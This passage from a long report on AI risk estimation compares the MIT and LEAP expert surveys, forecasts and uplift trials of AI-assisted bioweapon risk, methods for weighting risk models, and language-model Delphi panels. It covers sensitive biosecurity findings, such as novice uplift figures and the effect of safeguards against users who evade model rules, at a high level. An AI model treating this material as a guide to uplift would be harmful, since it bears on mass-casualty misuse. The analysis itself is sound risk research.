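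Sherwood and colleagues therefore looked for places where the lines of evidence might depend on each other. They also repeated the calculation with different priors and with one line left out, and the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. Leaving out a line shows whether the answer depends too heavily on it, but can't reveal an error that affects every line, because that error remains whichever line the analyst removes.

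AI risk analysts can't yet copy this calculation in full. Climate scientists can work out the likelihoods because they can use physics to estimate roughly how much ice-age cooling to expect for each value of S. AI risk analysts have no comparable theory of what benchmark score to expect if the chance of a catastrophe is 2%. Often the lines of evidence don't even measure the same quantity, so the first step is to check whether they do.

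### Two panels of AI experts

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and the estimate for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21%.

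The same month, the Forecasting Research Institute finished the ninth wave of its LEAP survey. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. MIT's highest figure is about 70 times LEAP's figure for 2030.

The MIT survey was a Delphi study with three rounds, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. LEAP is a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The two surveys differ in almost every part of their design:

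| | MIT Delphi study | LEAP, ninth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September to November 2025 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 |
| Who answered | Specialists in AI risk, each rating only the risks they knew about | AI experts, superforecasters and the public |
| Catastrophe | Over a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to rights, democracy or privacy | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, directly caused by AI |
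| Answer format | 100 points divided among five levels of severity | A probability for a defined event |
| Assumption about policy | No new measures against AI risk | None |
| Published figure | Mean | Median |

### How much of the gap the designs explain

The definition of a catastrophe matters most. LEAP's threshold of ten per cent of humanity is about 820 million people, 820 times MIT's threshold of a million deaths. Suppose the MIT experts were thinking only of deaths, and the probability of a disaster falls with the square root of its death toll. Their 21.5% chance of a million deaths would then imply a 0.75% chance of 820 million. If the probability instead falls in proportion to the death toll, the figure would be 0.03%. LEAP's 0.3% lies between the two, so the difference in thresholds alone could explain the whole gap.

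The probability could plausibly fall steeply as the death toll rises if smaller disasters lead governments to impose protective measures. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that some LEAP forecasters expected this to happen before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. Someone who expects this response can consistently think that a disaster with a million deaths is fairly likely and one with 820 million is very unlikely.

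The MIT experts were probably considering more than deaths. The scale covered ten areas of harm, and MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the most severe level reached in any area. So an expert could assign points to "catastrophic" because of a total surveillance state or large financial losses, without expecting anyone to die. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions".

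The financial threshold may also be easier to reach than it looks. MIT's question covered harm over five years and did not require it to come from a single event. The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion during testing because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. In LEAP, the median expert expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progress is slow. Unless losses fall in some years, they would total more than $150 billion between 2026 and 2030. Much of this crime would happen without AI, but an expert who added up yearly losses could easily reach the $100 billion threshold.

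LEAP also asked about a smaller harm, which makes a better comparison. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15.5%, and the superforecasters' answers give 17.5%. Multiplying medians is a rough method, but these figures are surprisingly close to MIT's 21%.

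The two panels' estimates are close partly because LEAP's event has a much lower death threshold, 50 rather than a million. The panels still disagree a lot if the MIT experts were mostly concerned about deaths, but barely disagree if they were mostly concerned about financial harm. The published averages don't separate the areas of harm, so nobody can tell which is true.

Recruitment probably raised MIT's figures. The researchers invited people from a database, asked them to nominate colleagues and let others volunteer. Of the 826 people invited from the database or nominated, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey about its dangers, and each expert rated only their own fields, where they may be more worried than experts in other fields. LEAP's experts cover a wider range of specialities, but forecasters on LEAP and other panels have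 repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so LEAP's figures may be too low.

LEAP's answers suggest how large that second bias could be. The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if AI progress up to then is rapid, and at 0.08% if it is slow. An expert who became certain of rapid progress would therefore raise the estimate from 0.3% to about 1%. This threefold increase would close only a small part of a 70-fold gap.

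The answer format may also have raised MIT's figures. Its experts divided points among five boxes, which LEAP's panel did not have to do, and people tend to put something in every box. An even split would put 20% on the worst level. If an expert believes that level has a 1% chance but moves a fifth of the way towards an even split, the answer will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%.

MIT's use of means matters too, because a few very high answers raise a mean but barely affect a median. The MIT experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the typical expert's answer may have been well below the published mean.

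Finally, the MIT experts assumed that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risk. When they instead assumed sensible, cost-effective measures, their average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The LEAP forecasters were free to expect new laws and safeguards, and many probably did.

Each MIT figure covers a single type of risk, while LEAP's covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe, which would make LEAP's figure higher. Nearly all the other differences in design would make MIT's figures higher than LEAP's, even if the two panels held identical beliefs.

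The 70-fold gap is therefore poor evidence that the experts disagree. Some disagreement probably remains, mostly about whether AI could kill very large numbers of people within a few years. The simplest way to find out would be to ask each group the other's question. LEAP's experts could estimate the chance of AI causing a million deaths by 2030, and MIT's could estimate the chance of it killing 10% of humanity. If the two groups' answers to the same question still differed by a factor of ten, the analyst would know that the experts disagree and could ask them why.

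### Why the 24 probabilities can't be added

The sum of MIT's 24 figures is the expected number of types of risk that turn catastrophic, not the probability of an AI catastrophe. Eighteen of the figures are at least 10% and the other six are at least 5%, so they add up to at least 210%, or 2.1. The sum can exceed one because several types of risk can turn catastrophic together.

Treating the risks as independent gives an answer that is below 100% but not credible. The chance that at least one turns catastrophic would be at least 1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6, or 89%. If the less likely risks turned catastrophic only when the most likely one did, the chance would be 21.5%. An analyst can't tell from the survey where the true chance falls between these figures.

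The risk categories must overlap a lot. MIT's definition of dangerous capabilities includes weapons development and cyber-offence, which the weapons and cyberattacks category also covers, so a single AI-enabled attack could count under both. Another category, competition between AI developers, is more a cause of other risks than a separate way for people to come to harm. Different experts also rated different risks, with 34 to 163 answering for each, so the 24 averages don't describe any one person's beliefs. In the press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers warned against combining the averages.

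The figures are more useful for comparing risks within the survey, because the format and the averaging affected all of them. But small differences still mean little. For example, the 95% interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for competition between developers (12.0% to 21.6%, with an average of 16.6%).

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Biological risk is a better test of triangulation because researchers have studied it with forecasts, capability tests and randomised trials. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

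The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. The participants then estimated the risk again for each of 13 possible advances in AI, assuming researchers had observed it by early 2026. One was a language model that matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about laboratory problems. Given that advance, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers. An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people.

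The experts thought safeguards could prevent most of the increase. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safety rules, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

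Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey. Although the experts underestimated the speed of AI progress, as forecasters usually do, their conditional forecasts can still be used. An expert who gave a probability of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI reached that level should now say about 1.5%, unless something else has changed their mind.

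The 1.5% estimate could be wrong, because the experts had to guess how much a high score on a written test would help someone who wanted to cause an epidemic. The test result can't show whether they guessed well, but other kinds of evidence can help check their guesses.

### Capability tests and uplift trials

Before comparing the results, an analyst should write down what each line of evidence measures and which way it is likely to mislead. For AI's effect on the risk of an epidemic, the list might look like this:

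| Evidence | Quantity measured | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Expert forecasts | Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, with and without certain AI abilities | Too low on how soon AI gains the abilities; unclear on how much they matter |
| Written capability tests | An AI system's accuracy on difficult questions | Too high, because they leave out hands-on skill and everything else an attacker needs |
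| Uplift trials on paper or computer | How much AI improves novices' plans and answers | Too high, for the same reason |
| Uplift trials in a laboratory | How much AI helps novices complete practical work | Too low for current AI, because the models are older and the participants are beginners with limited time |
| Record of past epidemics | How often people have caused one | Too low, because most of the record predates capable AI |

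The written tests gave the most alarming results. In the 2025 paper that introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while o3 scored 44%.

Trials using written and computer-based tasks also found large effects. In a small trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out a serious increase in risk and released the model with stronger protections. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did even better on their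 own, which suggests that people more skilled at using AI could get more help from it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest laboratory trial, found much less benefit from AI. In the trial, 153 novices attempted practical tasks over eight weeks. Of those with a language model, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A statistical model fitted to all the tasks together estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

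The trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase in novices' success with the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The completion rates correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other, so the 95% interval for AI's effect on completion runs from roughly a fifth of the internet-only rate to almost three times it.

Both sets of results are what an analyst would expect from the table, so the two kinds of trial are easier to reconcile than they first appear. AI gave novices a lot of knowledge, but in mid-2025 that knowledge did not carry over well to practical work. The true effect of those models on what a novice could do was probably between the two results and closer to the laboratory one, because an attacker has to do the work as well as plan it.

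That makes the experts' fivefold increase look high, but doesn't refute it. The trial measured whether novices succeed, while the forecast was about the yearly risk of an epidemic, which also depends on how many people try and how skilled they are. AI could encourage more people to try, or help a trained biologist with one difficult step, and a trial of novices would not measure either effect. An analyst judging the models of mid-2025 could reasonably choose a central estimate between 0.3% and 1.5%. The laboratory result is weaker evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, so there is a better case for an estimate near or above 1.5% for those models.

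An analyst could also apply the climate scientists' calculation to a narrower question, such as whether AI at least doubles a novice's chance of completing practical work. Suppose the analyst starts at 50% and uses invented likelihoods. The written test results and the computer-based trials are each 1.5 times as probable if the answer is yes as if it is no, and the laboratory result is half as probable. The odds are then 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125, or a probability of 53%. But neither of the first two involves practical work, and if the analyst counts them as one line of evidence because of this shared weakness, the odds fall to 0.75 and the probability to 43%. Real likelihoods would raise the same difficulty. Most of the available evidence on AI and biology comes from written tests and computer-based trials, so more studies of this kind change the estimate less than independent evidence would.

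### When agreement misleads

Agreement between lines of evidence is persuasive only if they could have disagreed. Expert opinion and test results are often not independent, because AI experts read the published evaluations. If nine experts raise their estimates after reading about o3's score on a virology test, an analyst may count ten pieces of evidence (nine opinions and the test) when most of the evidence comes from the test. If the test later turned out to be flawed, for example because its answers had leaked into the model's training data, all ten would lose much of their value.

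Double counting can change the result a lot. Suppose an expert starts at 0.3%, reads about a test result and moves to 1.5%. An analyst then takes the 1.5% as a prior and updates it on the same test result, using a likelihood ratio of five. The odds rise from 0.015 to 0.076, which is a probability of 7%. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is almost five times too high because the test result has been counted twice.

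Forecasts by AI systems have the same problem. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These figures are consistent with LEAP's 0.3% and 2%, but AI systems learn from published text, including earlier surveys by the same institute.

Analysts can partly avoid counting the same evidence twice by asking each expert which few pieces of evidence affected their estimate most, and what they would have estimated without each one. If seven of nine experts name the same evaluation, their agreement deserves little more weight than the evaluation itself. Experts may not know exactly what influenced them, so questioning some of the panel before an important result comes out and the rest afterwards is safer. The earlier group's answers can't depend on the result, and the difference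 between the two groups gives a rough measure of how much the result changed the experts' estimates.

Conditional forecasts go further, because experts say in advance what they would conclude from a result. Participants in the biological risk study gave their estimates before anyone had reported o3's score, so an analyst can use that score to choose between their answers without counting it twice. A panel today could do the same for a larger laboratory trial with current models, by estimating the risk if AI doubles novices' success and the risk if it makes no difference. Such a trial would also add more than another written test, since few of the existing lines of evidence are likely to underestimate the risk.

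## Combining several risk models

An analyst can have sound evidence for every input and still combine them wrongly. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps and causes a risk model should include and how they connect. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, a model with independent steps gave a success rate of about 8%, and one that allowed for differences in attackers' skill gave 30%. Varying each step's success rate from 55% to 65% moves the first model's estimate only between 5% and 12%, so no amount of sampling within that range would produce the second model's 30%.

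Nobody knows how often an AI risk model's structure matters more than its inputs, but structural mistakes have caused some famous errors in other fields. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and heat conduction to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so better temperature measurements would not have corrected his estimate. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

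One remedy is to build a larger risk model that contains the rival structures as special cases, for example by adding attacker skill as a variable. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, prefer this in principle but say it can take a lot of work. The alternative is to keep several risk models and weight each one.

### Three ways to set the weights

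Write pₖ for the probability that risk model k gives to an event and wₖ for its weight, with the K weights adding up to 1. The combined probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

This is the same arithmetic as a weighted mean of experts' probabilities. The methods differ in how they choose the weights.

Bayesian model averaging treats each weight as the probability that the model is the true one. Bayes' rule gives

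wₖ = P(data | model k) P(model k) / Σⱼ P(data | model j) P(model j)

Here P(model k) is the model's weight before the analyst sees the data. P(data | model k), the marginal likelihood, is the probability the model assigned to the data in advance, averaged over the prior for its inputs. The analyst therefore needs a prior weight for each model, outcomes that all the models could have predicted, and a careful prior for every input. The priors for inputs can have a large effect. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data show that a quantity probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a standard deviation of 10 to one of 100 hardly changes the estimate, but cuts the model's posterior probability to about a tenth.

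Stacking does not ask whether any model is true. It chooses the weights that would have predicted best. The analyst removes each of n outcomes in turn, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability pₖ(yᵢ) that model k gives to the missing outcome yᵢ. The weights are those that maximise the average logarithmic score:

(1/n) Σᵢ ln[ Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ) ]

Stacking needs no prior weights, but it needs many observed outcomes. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor when a model had fewer than five observations per parameter.

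Equal weights, wₖ = 1/K, require no outcome data, but the combined estimate then depends on which models are in the set. If two models give risks of 1% and 10%, their average is 5.5%. If another team builds a near-copy of the 1% model, the average falls to 4%, although nobody has learned anything about the risk. Bayesian model averaging has the same problem unless the analyst splits the prior weight between the copies. Stacking avoids it because a copy adds no new predictions.

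### Results in weather and epidemic forecasting

*Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) analyses two-day temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. Each place and day had five forecasts, all from one weather model started with different estimates of the current conditions. If the five had captured all the uncertainty, the actual temperature would have fallen between the lowest and highest forecasts two-thirds of the time, but it did so only 29% of the time. The spread between similar models is therefore a poor measure of how wrong they may all be.

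Raftery and colleagues corrected each temperature forecast for its past bias, put a bell curve around it and weighted it using the previous 25 days of data. The combined 90% intervals contained the actual temperature 90% of the time and were 66% shorter than intervals based only on the usual range of temperatures. The typical error was 7% lower than that of the best single forecast. They called the method Bayesian model averaging, but it is close to stacking because they chose the weights that made the combined forecast best fit recent temperatures. In one example, the third most accurate of the five forecasts got a weight of only 0.03 because it was almost a copy of another.

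Epidemic forecasters have combined models well without weighting them. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) compared 28 models that predicted weekly deaths in the United States up to four weeks ahead. A simple combination of all the forecasts had 39% less error than a baseline that expected no change, and beat every individual model overall. In European data, most of the benefit of combining models came from the first three or four, and selecting or weighting models by their recent accuracy rarely improved on the plain median (Becker, Sherratt et al., 2026, *The influence of ensemble size and composition*).

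Results from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention help explain why weighting is hard. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining influenza forecasts over three seasons. In each season, some weighted combination beat the unweighted median, but not consistently the same one. For national forecasts, a mean weighted by accuracy over the previous two weeks had 20% less error than the unweighted median in 2024–25, but more than twice as much in 2022–23.

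Combining models did not remove the errors they shared. Cramer and colleagues found that the COVID-19 models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the organisers stopped including case forecasts for more than one week ahead in their main combined forecast in September 2021 because they were too unreliable. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* cites a study of West Nile virus in which an average of past years beat the combined forecast and most of the individual models.

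Becker and colleagues also found no clear advantage in mixing different types of model, but this may not weaken the case for varied structures in AI risk models. They scored forecasts mostly one or two weeks ahead, and new data helped correct all the models every week. Models of an AI catastrophe get no such correction, so a structural error can persist for years.

### Weights without outcomes

Suppose one risk model gives a 1% annual chance of an AI catastrophe, another gives 10%, and the analyst starts with equal weights. The table shows the combined estimate for the following year.

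| Method | Before any data | After one year without a catastrophe | After one year with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 5.5% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Stacking | No answer | 1% | 10% |
| Equal weights | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

A quiet year had a 99% chance under the first model and a 90% chance under the second. After one such year, Bayesian model averaging therefore raises the first model's weight from 50% to only 52.4% (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90)). The second model's weight would fall below 5% only after 31 quiet years, and by then AI would have changed so much that neither model would still apply.

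The analyst's initial weights affect the result far more than the year of data does. An analyst who put 80% of the weight on the first model would start with an estimate of 2.8% and lower it to 2.7% after the quiet year. Stacking is even less suitable, because a quiet year always favours the model with the lowest estimate, and stacking then gives that model all the weight, however little evidence there is for it.

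The analyst could instead score the models on something that happens often, such as monthly losses from ransomware. The scores would help the analyst choose between models of ransomware. For catastrophes, they have the same problem as seed questions, since a model can predict ordinary crime well and still be wrong about extreme events. Until there is better evidence, the analyst should publish the 1% and 10% estimates next to the average, say who chose the weights, and identify the assumption on which the two models differ.

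### When every risk model is wrong

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is true. Yao and colleagues tested it in a case where none was, using data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidate models centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulate, averaging puts nearly all the weight on the model centred on 3, the closest one. Stacking keeps a mixture of models and predicts better, except when there are very few data. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) raises the same concern about statistical models written by a language model, since there is no reason to expect a true one among them. There is no reason to expect a true one among AI risk models either, so a weight close to 100% would mean only that a model did better than the other candidates.

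Stacking can't correct an omission that all the models share. Suppose three risk models put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and all leave out a pathway that has a 3% annual chance of causing one. If the models are otherwise right and the pathways are independent, the true figure is about 4% to 5%. No set of weights can produce an answer above 2%, because a weighted average lies between the lowest and highest estimates. The models' close agreement would also make the wrong answer look more reliable. An analyst can allow for this only by adding a separate term for what the whole set may have missed.

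### When a flaw matters more than the estimate

Ord and colleagues propose a term of this kind for very small risks. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A reported risk of one in a billion is only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the estimate is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

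A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, which put the risk from one type of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

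When the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived. Correcting this gave an even lower estimate, below one in a trillion per year. Correcting a flaw can therefore lower an estimate as well as raise it, but in absolute terms an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall.

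Most published estimates of AI risk are not small enough for the chance of a flawed model to matter much. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". If a model gives a risk of 2% but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the combined estimate is only 2.3%.

The argument matters more when a company multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards. If four safeguards each fail one time in a hundred and their failures are independent, all four will fail together one time in 100 million. But if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single weakness defeats all four, the risk of them failing together is at least one in a thousand. Looking for that weakness would be far more useful than adding a fifth safeguard of the same kind.

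Separate arguments reduce the chance of an undetected flaw if they don't share a weakness, as with lines of evidence in triangulation. For example, physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. They also argued that, if dangerous black holes could last, natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

### Different questions and agreement on rankings

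At the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues found growing agreement among the 22 experts that the field will need several risk models, partly because different questions require different structures. A regulator deciding whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold and uses cautious assumptions. A company choosing between safeguards needs a model of the causes each safeguard would affect, but may need only a rough estimate of the total risk.

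The workshop paper also recommends comparing models that answer the same question with different assumptions. It suggests averaging their results, as weather and epidemic forecasters do, but those forecasters can check their models against new outcomes every day or week. A more practical suggestion for AI is to check whether the models rank possible measures in the same order, even if their totals differ, because this comparison doesn't require outcome data.

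Epidemics provide some encouraging evidence that models can agree on how to rank options even when their projections differ. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, every model ranked full reopening worst, although their projections of total infections under it varied widely. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* describes a similar pattern for Ebola. It also reports that in outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease, the relative merits of control measures can become clear fairly early, while projections of the outbreak's size still differ greatly.

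If several risk models give the same ranking of measures, that can settle which measure to try first, but not whether it is worth the money. Suppose two models put annual damage at $40 million and $400 million, and under both, staff training would prevent half of the damage and better spam filters a quarter. Training ranks first in both models. But if it costs $50 million a year, it loses money under the first model, where it prevents $20 million of damage, and prevents four times its cost under the second. The ranking could also be wrong if both models leave out the same type of attack.

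Jackson and colleagues do not describe any working ensemble of AI risk models, and they list how to combine the outputs as a question for future research. An ensemble needs models with different structures for the same harm, so SaferAI's nine cyber models, which apply the same structure to nine types of attack, don't qualify. AI-assisted phishing would be a sensible place to start, since SaferAI has modelled it with its risk equation and Jackson and Raman's team with a Bayesian network. Phishing is also common enough that analysts could check both models against reported losses and base at least some of the ensemble's weights on evidence.

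## Using AI systems as forecasters and panel members

An ensemble needs several members, but human forecasters are slow and expensive, so SaferAI used a human panel for only one of its nine cyber risk models. Analysts now use language models instead, in two ways. Some use them as members of an expert panel, where they estimate the many separate quantities in a risk model. Others ask them directly for the probability of a catastrophe. Both methods are cheap enough to repeat every week, but they are useful only if the AI systems are accurate and don't all make the same mistakes.

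### A Delphi panel of language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a Delphi study in which language models do every job except writing the questions and the briefing. The panel usually has five members, all running on the same model. Each member gets a persona, a short description of a professional background and way of thinking. For cyber risk, the personas are a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

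In the first round, each member reads the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons, without seeing the other answers. A language model acting as mediator then summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to individual members. The members read the summary and revise their answers. The final figure is the mean of the revised estimates, or the median if the quantity is skewed.

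The saving is enormous. Putting SaferAI's whole ransomware questionnaire to a panel running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11.

### Predicting hidden benchmark scores

Nobody knows the true values of most quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on numbers they could check. They took the published scores of AI agents on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a larger benchmark with 1,507 software vulnerabilities. They hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

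The panels were using real information about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Memorised scores don't explain the results. GPT-5.1's average error was 18.9 points when it had to recall each agent's Cybench score without seeing any others, compared with 4.5 in the main test.

Still, this was a fairly easy test, because the panel mostly had to place an agent between others whose scores it was given. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents shown. Risk models often require this kind of extrapolation, since they are used to estimate what would happen if attackers had a more capable AI system than any so far.

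The stated ranges were much less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This isn't a strict test of calibration, because the panel members did not attach a confidence level to their ranges. Still, Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

### Comparison with three human panels

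Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. The first was SaferAI's pilot study of March 2025, in which two groups disagreed about how much AI would help criminals develop malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried group by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group. The close match with one group shows that GPT-5.1's estimates were within the range of informed opinion, but because the two groups disagreed, it isn't evidence that those estimates were right.

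The second study was SaferAI's ransomware panel. The AI panels' probabilities were close to the human medians, but the numbers of attackers and attacks were not. These are the final medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 panel | Human panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacker groups | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |

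Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attacks a year for GPT-5.1, 12,000 for the humans and 158,000 for Opus 4.1. Both AI panels listed the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but disagreed about how much growth those obstacles would allow. Their written reasons therefore don't help an analyst choose between the two AI figures.

Most AI panel members misread one question in this study, and the mediator made the problem worse in the Opus panel. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average ransom, and was meant to cover only victims who pay, but four of the five members of each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. After mediation, the one Opus member who had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because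 it was unusually high compared with the others. In the Great Barrier Reef study, by contrast, discussion had corrected one person's misreading.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Every member's initial estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. An analyst could use an AI panel to find ambiguous wording before sending a questionnaire to human experts, even without planning to use the panel's estimates.

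The third study asked how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. For 2050, assuming strong warming, both AI panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, and the human experts gave 120. For 2300, the two AI panels' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Across the three studies, the AI panels agreed most closely with the humans when the answer was near a known starting value, and disagreed most over distant dates and open-ended counts.

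The personas added little variety. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. Mediation reduced the first gap to 0.5 but left the second at 4.4. The final spread within a panel therefore mostly reflects the fact that its members read the same summary. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the differences between models. An analyst setting up a five-member panel should use five different models rather than five personas on one model.

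### SaferAI's simulated experts

The simulated experts that SaferAI used for its other eight cyber risk models were even less varied. All five personas ran on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each followed fixed steps, breaking the benchmark task into parts, judging how hard they were, giving a first estimate, considering its uncertainty and then giving a final estimate. Murray and colleagues dropped the second round because it had not noticeably changed the quality of the estimates in early trials. A human specialist then checked all the results for implausible values.

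The team tested this method on the ransomware scenario that human experts had already estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the risk equation multiplies its quantities, halving three of them cuts the total to an eighth. The increase in total risk from AI was much larger with the human estimates, in some cases more than ten times as large.

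The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and were less consistent about when they gave wide ranges. The human panel's estimates increasingly allowed for extreme losses as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, but the simulated experts' estimates did not show this pattern. In some cases they even gave a lower risk for an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. A simple automatic check would catch this mistake.

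Murray and colleagues conclude that their other eight risk models may understate the risk. They probably do, but an analyst can't correct for this with a standard multiplier, because the direction of the error depends on which AI model makes the estimates. On the same ransomware questions, Opus 4.1 estimated far more attackers than the human panel did. The safest course is to have human experts estimate a sample of the quantities in every risk model, mostly counts and amounts of damage.

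### AIRO's forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI systems to forecast the catastrophe itself. It launched on 11 September 2026 and runs every week. It uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

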